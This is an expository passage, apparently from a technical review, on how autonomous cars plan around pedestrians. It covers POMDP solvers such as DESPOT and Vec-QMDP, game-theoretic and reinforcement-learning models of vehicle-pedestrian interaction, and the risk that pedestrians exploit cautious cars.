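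2. It chooses an action and simulates the next step, including what the sensors would detect.
3. It repeats this to some depth. A simple driving rule then takes the simulated car to the end of the horizon, which gives a rough cost for the rest of the journey (a rollout).
4. It passes the costs back up the tree, averaging over observations and keeping the cheapest action at each point.
5. The car carries out the best first action, updates its belief and starts again.

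The fourth step approximates the Bellman equation for beliefs,

V(b) = minₐ [ Σₛ b(s) · c(s, a) + Σₒ P(o | b, a) · V(b′) ]

where b′ is the updated belief after action a and observation o. The second sum is an average over observations, so a sample of them may be enough to estimate it.

POMCP and DESPOT are two well-known algorithms of this kind. In POMCP, which David Silver and Joel Veness introduced in 2010, every simulation starts from a fresh draw and has its own random events. At each point in the tree, POMCP tries the action with the lowest value of

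average cost so far − C · √(ln N / Nₐ)

where N is the number of simulations that have reached this point, Nₐ is the number that tried action a there, and C is a constant. The second term favours actions that it has rarely tried. Most simulations therefore go to actions that look good, but POMCP can take a long time to discover that an action with poor early results is actually the best.

DESPOT starts by drawing a fixed number of scenarios, K. Each scenario has a starting state and a random number for each later step, so each action has only one outcome within a scenario. All policies face the same pedestrians making the same chance movements, which makes the comparison fairer. With |A| actions and H steps, the tree now has at most K|A|^H end points. For three actions, seven steps and 100 scenarios, that is 218,700 instead of 22 billion.

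With the 90-step horizon that Bai and colleagues used, even this smaller tree is far too big to build in full. DESPOT therefore keeps two estimates for each branch. The pessimistic estimate comes from a simple default policy that the car could always follow, and the optimistic one assumes that nobody gets in the way. The search expands branches where the gap between the two estimates matters most and stops when time runs out.

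A small sample can also mislead the planner, because a policy might rely on a gap in the crowd that appears in all 100 scenarios by luck. DESPOT can reduce this risk by penalising larger policies, so that an extra branch is kept only if its benefit outweighs the penalty. According to Bai and colleagues, DESPOT has a much stronger worst-case guarantee than POMCP. The difference seems smaller in practice. *DESPOT* (2016), the journal paper on the method, reports that the method matched and sometimes outperformed POMCP on problems with up to 10⁵⁶ states.

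Rare events are a bigger problem for both methods. In the example at 46 metres, holding speed carries a penalty of 10 units if the chance of a pedestrian stepping out is 1 in 1,000, so the car should slow down. But about 90% of the time, a set of 100 random scenarios will include no such pedestrian. The planner then computes a penalty of zero for holding speed, and the car doesn't slow down.

In *Hybrid Online POMDP Planning and Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safer Self-Driving Cars*, Pusse and Klusch address this with a version called IS-DESPOT, which uses importance sampling: it draws dangerous outcomes more often than they really occur and gives them less weight. If the pedestrian steps out in half of the 100 scenarios, each of those 50 has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimated penalty for holding speed is then 50 × 0.002 × 10,000 / 100 = 10 units, the correct value. The technique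 works only if the planner oversamples the right events. In several of Pusse and Klusch's simulations with slow pedestrians about 35 m away, IS-DESPOT still drew no crashes, and the car kept its speed until it was too late to brake.

### A golf cart on a campus plaza

Bai and colleagues used DESPOT to drive a golf cart among pedestrians on their university campus in Singapore. They separated the choice of route from the choice of speed. About twice a second, a path planner called hybrid A* searched for a route that the cart could physically steer along and that avoided the busiest areas. If a pedestrian's intention was unclear, the planner added a penalty to the area around her. Otherwise it added the penalty along her most likely path.

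The POMDP controlled only the speed along this route. Its three actions were to accelerate at 0.5 m/s², keep the same speed, or slow down at 0.5 m/s². Combining these with the path planner's 37 possible changes of direction would have given 111 actions at every step.

In the model, each pedestrian either stands still or walks straight towards one of five places, such as a building entrance or a bus stop. The planner never assigns zero probability to any of these options, so its belief can recover when a pedestrian changes her mind. The modelled pedestrians do not react to the cart, so the cart is the only decision-maker, and the model omits both the second agent and the shared reward of a Dec-MDP.

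The speed planner ran three times a second on a four-core computer. The cart's top speed was 1.5 m/s, and a separate emergency brake took over if anyone came within 0.5 m. In one run, a pedestrian slowed down and stopped to make a phone call. Standing still soon became his most likely intention, but the cart kept slowing because the chance that he would walk on was still too high. It passed him once that chance had fallen. In another run, the cart drove through a crowd of almost 30 people. It slowed when several were about to cross its path, but kept its speed when a similar number nearby were walking away. Bai and colleagues describe individual runs and give no accident rate for the cart.

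They also ran more than 10,000 simulated trials with recorded pedestrian movements. They compared the planner with a reactive rule that speeds up when the nearest pedestrian is far away and slows down when she is close. A near miss means the vehicle came within 0.5 m of someone while moving faster than 1 m/s.

| Speed control | Near misses | Average time | Total acceleration and braking |
|---|---|---|---|
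| POMDP planner | 0.43% | 38.6 s | 6.3 m/s² |
| Reactive rule | 1.92% | 48.4 s | 7.9 m/s² |

The planner was both safer and faster, probably because the rule slows the vehicle down for anyone nearby, including people who are walking away. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is a very weak baseline. The recorded pedestrians also could not step aside for the vehicle, as people near a moving vehicle might.

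These results do not carry over directly to road speeds. At a deceleration of 0.5 m/s², the cart stops from 1.5 m/s in 2.3 m, but a car at 50 km/h would need 193 m. The car would also travel 4.6 m between plans, compared with half a metre for the cart.

### PORCA's motion model and parallel search

*PORCA* keeps the separate path planner and the three speed actions but replaces the pedestrians who walk in straight lines with ones who avoid collisions. It builds on a crowd simulation method called ORCA. When two people are about to collide, ORCA finds the smallest change in their relative velocity that would prevent a collision for a set time, and each person makes half of that change. Each then chooses the permitted velocity closest to their preferred velocity.

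PORCA changes the equal split when a pedestrian is less than 1.5 m from the vehicle. At a distance of x metres, her share is

r = 0.5 + 0.45 × (1 − x/1.5)

so at half a metre she makes 80% of the change. PORCA also adds a penalty for walking more slowly than she wants to, which grows the longer something holds her up. Without it, two simulated people who meet head-on may both stop instead of stepping around each other.

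On 46 recorded walking paths, PORCA predicted the next three seconds with an average error below 0.4 m in 80% of cases. The figure was 76% for ORCA, 67% for assuming that the pedestrian walks straight to the destination, and 52% for assuming constant velocity. The first three methods used the pedestrian's true destination, which a car would have to infer.

Simulating these interactions takes more computation. The planner can replan three times a second by using HyP-DESPOT, which searches several parts of the tree at once and runs many simulations in parallel. The table shows the results of 300 trials per method, with 150 simulated pedestrians heading for seven destinations. A trial succeeded if the vehicle arrived within six minutes.

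| Method | Trials that succeeded | Collision rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 100% | 3.3% | 71 s |
| Hybrid A* controlling path and speed | 100% | 2.3% | 50 s |
| Reactive rule | 82% | 0% | 183 s |
| POMDP, straight-line pedestrians | 91% | 0% | 105 s |
| POMDP, PORCA pedestrians | 96% | 0% | 74 s |

The collision rates and times cover only successful trials. The full planner had about 289 of those, so a measured collision rate of zero is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%. More importantly, the simulated pedestrians moved according to PORCA, so the planner's model of them was almost perfect. When a stationary crowd blocked the way, the vehicle using the planner edged forward and people moved aside, as the model predicted, while the vehicle using the reactive rule never got through.

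*PORCA* also tested the planner on a robot scooter with a top speed of 1 m/s. The scooter avoided the pedestrians on a campus plaza in every trial, though the paper does not give the number of trials.

### Steering as well as speed

A vehicle on a fixed path can avoid a pedestrian crossing it only by passing before she arrives or waiting until she has gone. *Intention-Aware Navigation in Crowds with Extended-Space POMDP Planning* (Gupta, Hayes and Sunberg, 2022) lets DESPOT choose direction and speed together. This raises the number of actions from 4 to as many as 11, and the number of possible five-step sequences from 1,024 to up to 161,051. The search therefore cannot go as deep in the same time and depends more on its rollouts. The rollouts need a sensible route from anywhere the vehicle might end up, so the method computes routes to the destination in advance for the whole area.

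Gupta and colleagues compared a planner that controlled both speed and steering with one that controlled only speed, simulating up to 400 pedestrians in a 100 m square. Both planners had half a second per plan, drew 100 scenarios and considered the six nearest pedestrians. With 400 pedestrians and no fixed obstacles, a car-like vehicle with a top speed of 4 m/s averaged 81 s per trip when the planner could steer and 110 s when it controlled only speed. For a slower robot that could move in any direction, steering cut the average from 116 s to 90 s but raised the number of sudden stops per trip from 0.9 to 1.4. Gupta and colleagues attribute the extra stops to DESPOT's difficulty with large action sets, which limited the planner to a few steering angles. No vehicle came within a metre of a pedestrian while moving, but the simulated vehicles could stop instantly, which a real car cannot do.

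The difference was larger still in *Beyond Fixed Goal Delivery* (Gupta, Aladum and colleagues, 2026), which simulated a small robot that had to reach a moving person in a crowd, with 500 trials at each crowd size. With 50 people in a 50 m square, the planners performed about equally well. With 200 people, the planner that controlled both speed and steering reached its target without getting too close to anyone in 97% of trials, compared with 66% for the better of two speed-only planners. The simulated people did not react to the robot.

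Gupta (2024) reports in *Efficient Continuous Space BeliefMDP Solutions for Navigation and Active Sensing* that planning both together also worked better on a real car-like vehicle, but gives no figures.

A car in a traffic lane has much less room to steer than a robot in an open square, so it probably gains less. But even a narrow range of positions could help, as moving half a metre further out helped beside the van.

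### Solving for each pedestrian separately

If six pedestrians each have six possible intentions, there are 46,656 combinations. DESPOT does not need to list them, because each scenario draws one intention for each person. But every extra person makes the simulations slower, so these planners consider only the nearest six. The plan may therefore leave out someone further away who is running towards the car's path.

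Utility decomposition solves a small problem for each pedestrian or group, instead of one large joint problem, and combines the resulting values to choose one action. Bouton (2018), in *Utility Decomposition for Planning under Uncertainty for Autonomous Driving*, proposes grouping the car with two other road users or obstacles. Ten pedestrians would give 45 such groups, and each group's problem is small enough to solve before the drive.

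The combined values can lead to the wrong action. Suppose there are two pedestrians in the 46-metre example, and each has a 1 in 15,000 chance of stepping out. For either one alone, the penalty is 0.67 units for holding speed and 1.00 for easing off, so the car should hold its speed. But the chance that at least one of them steps out is about 1 in 7,500, which is high enough to justify easing off.

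| Method | Cost of holding speed | Cost of easing off | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the higher cost | 0.67 | 1.00 | Hold speed |
| Add the costs | 1.33 | 2.00 | Hold speed |
| Solve for both together | 1.33 | 1.00 | Ease off |

Choosing the most cautious of the separate actions, as Bandyopadhyay and colleagues did, also fails here because both separate solutions recommend holding speed. Taking the higher cost ignores one of the risks. Adding the costs includes both risks but counts the same delay twice. Counting the delay once would fix this example. *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that adding values can be optimal under certain conditions when the reward is a sum of separate parts.

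Solving for each pedestrian separately would not help if the car could avoid one only by speeding up and the other only by braking. Each solution would then contain a safe manoeuvre and have a low cost, but the car could not carry out both manoeuvres.

Bouton trains a neural network to estimate the error in the combined value, then adds the estimate as a correction. This is easier than learning the whole value from scratch because the combined solution is already a reasonable starting point. In simulations of a crosswalk with a blocked view, the correction reduced collisions and made trips more efficient. Bouton lists the lack of safety guarantees as an open problem.

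### Learned estimates inside the search

A neural network can also estimate the value of branches that the search has no time to explore. Pusse and Klusch's HyLEAP uses one to supply the optimistic estimates in IS-DESPOT. After each simulated drive, they trained the network to predict the total reward the car had received and the actions the planner had chosen. Training took 40,000 drives over seven days. Unlike an estimate that assumes an empty road, the network's estimate might be too pessimistic, which could cause the search to neglect the branch with the best plan.

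HyLEAP was tested in simulation on nine types of pedestrian accident from a German road-accident study, with car speeds of up to 50 km/h. Many of the scenes were deliberately difficult, so the crash rates do not represent ordinary driving.

| Method | Crashes | Average impact speed | Near misses | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyLEAP | 3.01% | 14.3 km/h | 8.2% | 0.28 s |
| IS-DESPOT without learning | 2.95% | 16.4 km/h | 6.2% | 0.27 s |
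| Neural network without search | 3.88% | 19.2 km/h | 8.3% | 0.01 s |
| Reactive rule | 3.29% | 5.4 km/h | 6.9% | 0.001 s |

HyLEAP was the safest method in five of the nine accident types, but across all nine it had slightly more crashes and more near misses than the planner without learning. In a separate test with four pedestrians crossing from both sides, it crashed in 6.3% of scenes, compared with 6.6% for IS-DESPOT. The learned estimates therefore did more to change which situations the car handled well than to improve its overall safety. The reactive rule's crashes happened at much lower speeds, a difference that crash counts don't measure.

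### Planning in milliseconds

More recent planners save time by choosing fewer actions that each last longer. *BoT-Drive* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) gives the car three actions: follow the lane, change to the left or change to the right. Each lasts two or four seconds, while a standard driver model controls the speed and steering. A nine-second plan requires about five decisions, so there are at most 243 possible sequences. If the car chose among the three actions every half-second, there would be 387 million.

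BoT-Drive uses no learned value estimates. In 2025, the same five researchers published Hi-Drive, which appears to be the same planner under a new name.

In nuPlan, a collection of recorded traffic scenes that a planner drives through in simulation, BoT-Drive collided in 0.81% of 1,118 regular scenes and 4.41% of 272 difficult ones. The rates fell to 0% and 1.47% when its developers excluded collisions that they attributed to simulated pedestrians being unable to react. By that count, all of the roughly nine collisions in regular scenes involved pedestrians. Excluding such collisions is reasonable only if a real pedestrian would have stepped back.

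The fastest planner of this kind is now Vec-QMDP, which Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) developed from Hi-Drive. It uses the QMDP assumption that all uncertainty disappears after the first action. Each sampled scenario then becomes a separate problem, so eight processor cores can work on 64 scenarios in parallel, with each core applying the same instruction to eight of them at once. The car chooses from nine actions (three routes with three sideways positions each) and makes four decisions in an eight-second plan.

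| Planner | Planning time | Distance travelled at 50 km/h | nuPlan score, regular scenes | nuPlan score, difficult scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Drive | 503 ms | 7.0 m | 93.0 | 83.1 |
| HyP-DESPOT | 259 ms | 3.6 m | 93.1 | 82.8 |
| Vec-QMDP | 14 ms | 0.2 m | 93.2 | 84.2 |

The scores are out of 100 and combine safety, progress and compliance with traffic rules, in simulations where other vehicles react. Hi-Drive takes much longer than the tenth of a second that the BoT-Drive paper gives as an example of its replanning interval. The times exclude the neural network that predicts how other road users will move. With that included, Vec-QMDP takes 65 ms, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 0.9 m. These measurements come from a server processor. Based on earlier results, the developers expect a chip designed for vehicles to be about 2.2 times slower.

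Computing time therefore no longer seems to be the main obstacle for this simplified kind of POMDP. Vec-QMDP's scores stop improving after about 14 ms, even when it is allowed 100 ms, so a faster computer would probably not make it drive better. The simplifications still matter around pedestrians. Like other QMDP planners, Vec-QMDP places no extra value on getting a better view. Each sampled pedestrian also follows a path fixed before the search begins, so in the plan pedestrians do not react when the car slows down or speeds up.

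## Pedestrians who react to the car

A pedestrian at the kerb watches how fast a car is coming and whether it is slowing down, so the car's speed affects the probability that she will cross. A planner that gives each simulated pedestrian a fixed path does not account for this effect.

In the 46-metre example, easing off was worthwhile if the chance of her stepping out was above about 1 in 10,000. If half of all pedestrians cross once they see the car ease off, the expected penalty for easing off rises to 3.5 units (1 for delay plus 0.5 × 5 for braking and waiting). Easing off is then worthwhile only if more than 3.5 in 10,000 pedestrians (about 1 in 2,900) would step out in front of a car that held its speed. Between those two thresholds, a planner with a fixed forecast slows down and then has to wait for people who cross because it slowed. That is a mistake if only the car's time counts,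 but the shared reward of a Dec-MDP would include the time the pedestrian saves, and might still favour easing off.

A fixed forecast can also be dangerous. Suppose the car slows to 30 km/h, a pedestrian stands still for a second, and the planner lowers its estimate of the probability that she will cross. The car then speeds up again, perhaps just as she decides that it was slowing for her.

People do respond to a car's speed in this way. Dang (2026), in *Social-Aware Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Coupled Decision-Making and Behavior Planning*, studied human drivers and pedestrians in virtual reality and found that the car's distance and acceleration most influenced whether pedestrians crossed. In *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024), 92% of participants let the car pass first when it did not yield. When it did yield, it stopped 4 m short of them. Most groups set off on average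 only when it was 6 to 7 m away, so many people apparently waited until it had almost stopped. Participants who saw a display of sweeping pedestrian icons on the car set off earlier, when it was 9.7 m away.

### Holding speed to go first

*A POMDP Treatment of Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (Hsu, Gopalswamy and colleagues, 2020) includes the pedestrian's reaction in the car's model. One hidden variable is who the pedestrian thinks will cross first, which can change at every step. The probability of a change depends on how much time she has before the car arrives and on whether she is reckless or cautious, which is also hidden.

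| Pedestrian | Time before the car arrives | Chance that she intends to go first at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless | Long | 86–90% |
| Reckless | Short | 26–30% |
| Cautious | Long | 70–74% |
| Cautious | Short | 10–14% |

The higher figure in each row applies if the pedestrian already intended to go first. Her previous intention therefore matters far less than the gap, which the car can shorten by keeping its speed. Hsu and colleagues chose these numbers themselves and suggest that psychological experiments could supply better ones.

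The car receives a large penalty for being on the crossing at the same time as the pedestrian and a reward for higher speed, but no reward for signalling or for learning what the pedestrian intends. The DESPOT solver still found a policy that looks like communication. According to an earlier field study that Hsu and colleagues cite, human drivers in an ambiguous situation slow down first and then respond to what the pedestrian does. The simulated car instead kept up a fairly high speed relative to its maximum of 3 m/s (about 11 km/h). A cautious pedestrian slowed down and let it pass, while a reckless one sped up and the car had to adapt.

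Hsu and colleagues then ran 46 trials with a self-driving Lincoln on a university test ground. For safety, they used a manikin on a remote-control car as the pedestrian. A camera on a lamp post tracked it. If the manikin was approaching the crossing, the Lincoln slowed to 3 m/s, and the POMDP planner took over for the last 14 m. In one run, the manikin stopped at the kerb, and the Lincoln stopped slowing, held its speed and went first. In another, the manikin sped up to cross ahead of the Lincoln.

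The published account describes only examples and gives no collision count. The people steering the manikin also had a crossing order in mind, so the trials tested whether the car could work out their intention. They provide little evidence that the car's speed could change it.

In another simulation, the car could flash its headlights to offer the pedestrian priority. It did so often, despite a small penalty for each flash, and the two settled sooner who would go first. The modelled pedestrian always understood the signal, but a real one might not.

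In this model, the pedestrian reacts to the car according to probabilities fixed in advance. She has no reward or policy of her own, so the car is the only decision-maker, whereas a Dec-MDP would include the pedestrian as a second agent.

### Braking that a pedestrian can read

A car that intends to yield has the opposite problem, because she may not notice. Amann, Probst and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model*, explain why with the time gap τ, the car's distance from the pedestrian divided by its speed. If the car is d metres away at speed v and slows at a, the gap changes each second by

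a·d/v² − 1

At constant speed, the time gap changes at a rate of −1, since the car gets one second closer every second. To stop exactly at the pedestrian, the car must brake at v²/(2d), which makes the rate −½, so the gap still shrinks. A pedestrian who has already decided that the gap is too short sees it get even shorter until the car has almost stopped, even though the car is yielding. The gap grows only if the car brakes harder than v²/d, twice the braking it needs to stop.

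Amann and colleagues turn this into a probability that the pedestrian starts to cross each time she looks at the car. Their formula gives 63% of the weight to the time gap and 37% to how that gap is changing. For a car 40 m away travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h), the calculation is as follows.

| Braking | Change in time gap per second | Chance that she starts to cross at that look |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 s | 17% |
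| 1.25 m/s², just enough to stop at her | −0.5 s | 20% |
| 2.5 m/s² | 0 | 26% |
| 3.75 m/s² | +0.5 s | 33% |

The model assumes that the pedestrian looks once a second, so she may not notice brief braking. The planner generates many possible speed profiles, calculates how likely she is to have crossed at each moment under each one, and picks the one with the best combined score for the passengers' comfort, the car's progress, and the pedestrian's progress and waiting time. Counting her time brings the planner closer to the shared reward of a Dec-MDP, but it still models her with probabilities rather than choosing a policy for her.

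In simulations where the car started at 10 m/s, it kept a constant speed when the pedestrian was 30 m away. At 40 m it yielded, braking hard enough early on for the time gap to grow. At 90 m the model predicted that she would cross early without any signal from the car, and the car sped up slightly. Early, firm braking is the clearest signal at 40 m, and it is also safe because it leaves the car more room to stop.

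The case at 30 m is less reassuring because the formula gives a total chance of about 15% that she sets off if the car holds its speed and she looks when it is 3, 2 and 1 seconds away. The combined cost has no term for a collision. Amann and colleagues present the method as an addition to existing planners, so another part of the system would have to prevent collisions. They based the formula on earlier experiments with people but have not tested the planner with people. The formula also treats every look as her first, so it doesn't account for her becoming impatient.

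### Pedestrians who reason about the car

The probabilities above describe how a pedestrian reacts but not why. In a game-theoretic model, she has goals and works out what the car will probably do. The standard form assumes that both sides reason perfectly and reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither would want to change its action alone. Level-k models assume that people stop after a few steps of reasoning. A level-0 player ignores the other side's choices, a level-1 player responds to a level-0 opponent, and so on.

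The one-step example, in which the car keeps its speed or yields while the pedestrian goes or waits, shows how this works.

| Level | Pedestrian | Car |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes, as if the car were stationary | Keeps its speed, as if she were stationary at the kerb |
| 1 | Waits, expecting the car to keep its speed | Yields, expecting her to go |
| 2 | Goes, expecting the car to yield | Keeps its speed, expecting her to wait |

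The predicted action changes with each level of reasoning, so a car that misjudges the pedestrian's level by one does the wrong thing. A car and a pedestrian who reason at the same level also fail to coordinate, colliding at levels 0 and 2 and both stopping at level 1. More reasoning makes the encounter safer only if the car also has a good estimate of the pedestrian's level.

*Dynamic Game-Theoretical Decision-Making Framework for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction with Human Bounded Rationality*, by Meiting Dang and colleagues, adds two things to this scheme. The first is a belief about the pedestrian's level, which the car updates from her movements. The second is a chance of error. She takes an action with value Q with a probability proportional to

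exp(λQ)

where λ measures how rational she is. At λ = 0 she chooses at random, and as λ grows she settles on the best action. Suppose the car is yielding, so that going is worth −1 to her and waiting −3. At λ = 1 she goes 88% of the time. The car also updates its estimate of λ.

Under this rule, the worse an error is, the less often the pedestrian makes it. If the car keeps its speed, going is worth −1,000 and waiting −1. Even at λ = 0.01, when she chooses almost at random between options worth −1 and −3, she steps in front of that car only about once in 22,000 times. This may describe someone who is weighing the risk, but someone who has not seen the car is as likely to make a serious mistake as a minor one.

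Dang and colleagues limit reasoning to level 2 and use tree search to estimate the value of each action. A neural network trained on human driving in virtual reality suggests which accelerations to consider. In one simulation, the car was 46 m from the pedestrian and travelling at 34 km/h. The model estimated that she was probably a level-0 player who would cross, so the car slowed, and she crossed without it having to stop. When the car was 34 m away instead, the model predicted that she would wait, and she did. The researchers then repeated the second case with a pedestrian programmed to cross anyway. The car slowed gently at first, as before, but once she moved, its estimate of her rationality dropped, and it braked at about 3 m/s² and avoided her.

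They also started simulations from 100 situations in the virtual-reality data and ran each one 100 times.

| | Human drivers | Simulated car |
|---|---|---|
| Yielded to the pedestrian | 51% | 75% |
| Average speed | 9.47 m/s | 9.60 m/s |
| Average peak acceleration or braking | 2.23 m/s² | 1.87 m/s² |
| Collisions | None reported | 0.15% |

The car did not closely imitate the drivers. It yielded far more often than they did, yet it drove more smoothly and was slightly faster on average. A collision rate of 0.15% means about 15 collisions in 10,000 runs. The simulated pedestrians used the same kind of reasoning as the car's model of them, which probably made them easier to predict than real people. The car made a decision only every 0.8 s, travelling about 7.5 m between decisions.

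The framework has two players, but each has its own reward, and at run time the car solves only its own part of the problem. The framework therefore lacks both the shared reward and the joint plan of a Dec-MDP. For streets with many pedestrians, Dang's thesis replaces this approach with a crowd model, in which goals attract people and hazards repel them, and a driving policy that the car learns by trial and error.

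### Training the car and the pedestrians together

Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error in simulation, and several agents can learn at once. Many such systems train the agents centrally but run them separately. During training, a neural network called the critic receives the state of the whole simulated street, including things no agent can observe, and estimates how much reward will follow. Each agent also has a network called an actor, which chooses the agent's actions using only that agent's observations. Training makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than the critic estimated. After training, the engineers discard the critic, and each agent acts alone.

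A Dec-POMDP separates planning from acting in the same way. Learning avoids searching through every joint policy, of which there were about 10¹²¹ in the earlier seven-step example. But the policies it finds are not guaranteed to be the best pair, or even close to it.

*Modeling Interactions of Autonomous Vehicles and Pedestrians* (Trumpp, Bayerlein and Gesbert, 2021) uses independent learning, a simpler method with no central critic. Each agent treats the other as part of its surroundings, which makes learning less stable because those surroundings change as the other agent learns.

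In the simulation, the car starts 1 to 5 seconds from the crosswalk at 30 to 50 km/h. Each agent loses 0.01 points per tenth of a second and 10 points for a collision. Random errors with a standard deviation of up to 50% distort the pedestrian's observations to imitate misjudgement, while the car's errors stay at 5%. The study compares three pairings: a learning car with a pedestrian who walks whenever the time to collision is at least 3 seconds, two learning agents, and two agents that follow fixed rules.

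None of the pairings had any collisions when the pedestrian's errors were 0 or 10%. The learning car hit the rule-following pedestrian in 0.135% of episodes when her errors were 50%. When both agents learned, the median collision rate peaked at 0.125%, at errors of 30%, and then fell. The pair in which only the car learned did better at most error levels. Trumpp and colleagues suspect that training against a learning pedestrian would prepare a car better for real streets, but they did not test this.

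The car's brakes partly explain these low rates. They could slow the car at up to 9.8 m/s², and the paper describes no delay before they take effect, so the car could stop from 50 km/h in about 10 m, half the distance in the earlier examples.

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving Under Pedestrian Behavioral Uncertainty*, Aryan, Raghupathruni and colleagues (2026) use a central critic to train a car together with 12 pedestrians. Each pedestrian has a hidden tendency to jaywalk, drawn at random at the start of an episode. When a pedestrian decides to go, the chance that she crosses away from a crosswalk is a quarter of that tendency, so it is never more than 25%. The pedestrians learn only when to go and when to wait, and a script sets their routes. The car learns to steer, accelerate and brake at speeds up to 30 km/h. The critic receives every pedestrian's tendency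 during training, but the car never does.

In a Dec-POMDP all agents share one reward, but in this method the car and the pedestrians have separate rewards, which the critic blends in equal parts. Their networks also respond only to the current observation, whereas a Dec-POMDP policy can use everything an agent has observed.

For comparison, Aryan and colleagues trained another car with pedestrians who never wait. They then tested both cars with both kinds of pedestrian, in 500 episodes per combination.

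| Car's training | Pedestrians in the test | Reached its goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Never wait | 65% | 20% |
| Alone | Learned to wait | 65% | 16% |
| With learning pedestrians | Never wait | 76% | 16% |
| With learning pedestrians | Learned to wait | 78% | 14% |

The fall from 20% to 14% is the 30% reduction the paper reports. Part of it comes from pedestrians who learned to keep out of the way of a fast car. Against pedestrians who never wait, the new training lowered the car's collision rate from 20% to 16% over 500 episodes, a difference that could be due to chance. The improvement in how often the car reached its goal is much clearer.

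The four simple baselines were weak. The best of them steered towards the goal at full throttle, reaching it in 35% of episodes and colliding in 33%. Adding a rule to brake for pedestrians ahead raised collisions to 35%. Neither baseline fairly represents a working rule-based driving system.

Even the best combination hit someone in one episode out of seven. Aryan and colleagues say that the scenarios were deliberately difficult and that a real car would need separate safety layers. Jaywalkers made up 13% of crossings but 62% of collisions, so a jaywalking crossing was about 11 times as likely to end in a collision as one at a crosswalk. Within 3 m of a jaywalker, the car averaged 8.1 m/s, close to its top speed, compared with 5.4 m/s near people using a crosswalk. It had learned to slow down where people usually cross, but not in case someone crossed elsewhere.

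In another test, removing jaywalking altogether lowered the collision rate only from 16% to 15%. Much of the danger must therefore have come from something else, such as the way the car handled ordinary crossings.

### Whether simulated pedestrians behave like people

A car trained with simulated pedestrians learns to handle their habits, including any that real people don't have. In *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints*, Wang, Dogar and Markkula (2025) tested whether adding human physical limits makes simulated behaviour more realistic. They trained a simulated pedestrian and driver together, then compared their behaviour with 34 real encounters at a zebra crossing in Leeds.

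The simulated pedestrian and driver have visual limits that make distances harder to judge from further away, and harder still for the pedestrian if she is not looking towards the car. They also have motor limits. The pedestrian cannot change speed in the middle of a step, and speeding up or slowing down takes effort. The driver's acceleration can only change gradually. The table shows how far the simulated paths were from the real ones.

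| Model | Average error | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network copying the recorded behaviour | 5.9 m | 11.5 m |
| No human limits | 5.2 m | 11.8 m |
| Visual limits only | 4.6 m | 11.4 m |
| Motor limits only | 5.6 m | 9.4 m |
| Both | 2.9 m | 5.4 m |

Without motor limits, pedestrians could rush across without penalty, so they always went first and the driver never had to yield. With both limits, the model produced all the main patterns in the recordings, and the pedestrian learned to look towards the car when it mattered. But the model often had the pedestrian go first in encounters where the real car had gone first. Its average error was also 2.9 m, nearly the width of a traffic lane, so it is more useful for producing plausible encounters than for predicting a particular one. The 34 drivers were human, and people may treat an autonomous car differently.

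*A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* tests its simulated pedestrian against ten behaviour patterns from earlier research. The pedestrian responds only to the two nearest approaching vehicles in each lane, updates its decision every 0.3 s, and takes about another 0.35 s to change its movement. All ten patterns appeared after training without being programmed directly. For example, the pedestrian hesitates more in dense traffic, accepts shorter gaps after a long wait, and starts crossing earlier when a yielding car stops further away. The last result is consistent with the idea that early braking is easier for pedestrians to interpret.

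She also reproduces the more dangerous habit of crossing more readily in front of a faster car when the time gap is the same, probably because the faster car is further away. A 4-second gap is 56 m at 50 km/h and 33 m at 30 km/h. The formula of Amann and colleagues uses only the time gap and its rate of change, so it gives the same answer at both speeds and may underestimate how many people cross in front of fast cars.

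The comparison with people mostly concerns the direction of each effect, not its exact size. Vehicles hit the pedestrian in 7.5% of 10,000 simulated crossings, compared with 23.3% for the standard pedestrian in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The 7.5% rate is still far above that of any real street. The simulated drivers did not give way, which made crossing harder.

When developers retrained the model in slower, lighter traffic where drivers yielded more, the modelled pedestrian hesitated less, ran less and walked straight across more often. If people adapt in the same way, their behaviour around autonomous cars will depend on how those cars usually behave.

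### Crosswalk chicken

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) argues that pedestrians will take advantage of autonomous cars' caution. It compares crossing a road to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* explains that pedestrians today often wait even when they have the right of way, because a driver might be drunk or not paying attention. A cautious autonomous car removes that doubt, so they can step out and make it stop. UC Santa Cruz's summary adds that this could slow autonomous cars in cities and discourage people from adopting them.

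In the one-step example, even a chance of about 1 in 500 that the car would keep its speed was enough to make the pedestrian wait. Pedestrians might well think human drivers are that unreliable. If they come to think that an autonomous car fails to stop only once in 10,000 times, crossing becomes the better choice.

The learning pedestrian in the study by Trumpp and colleagues used the same tactic. When her observations were very unreliable, she learned to cross recklessly and rely on the car to avoid her. This helps explain why collisions fell at the highest error levels, since a pedestrian who nearly always crosses is easy to predict.

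There is some evidence from people too. In *Pedestrian Behavior Interacting with Autonomous Vehicles during Unmarked Midblock Multilane Crossings* (2023), participants entered the road at once when a yellow signal indicated that a car had detected them and would stop if they stepped out. Experiments can exaggerate this effect, however, partly because a mistake in virtual reality can't injure anyone. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle–Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) also notes that participants may step out without caution because they expect the car always to stop for them.

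Millard-Ball's argument that pedestrians can exploit a car's caution applies only where the car has enough room to brake. Pre-collision planning makes exploitation easier in this respect, because it keeps the car slow enough to stop wherever people might appear.

Pedestrians also have to know which cars are autonomous. The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* reports that Millard-Ball acknowledges in his paper that this will be difficult while the cars are still being introduced among human drivers. The difficulty of telling them apart protects autonomous cars, but this protection is likely to weaken as they become common, and it hardly applies to cars with obvious roof sensors.

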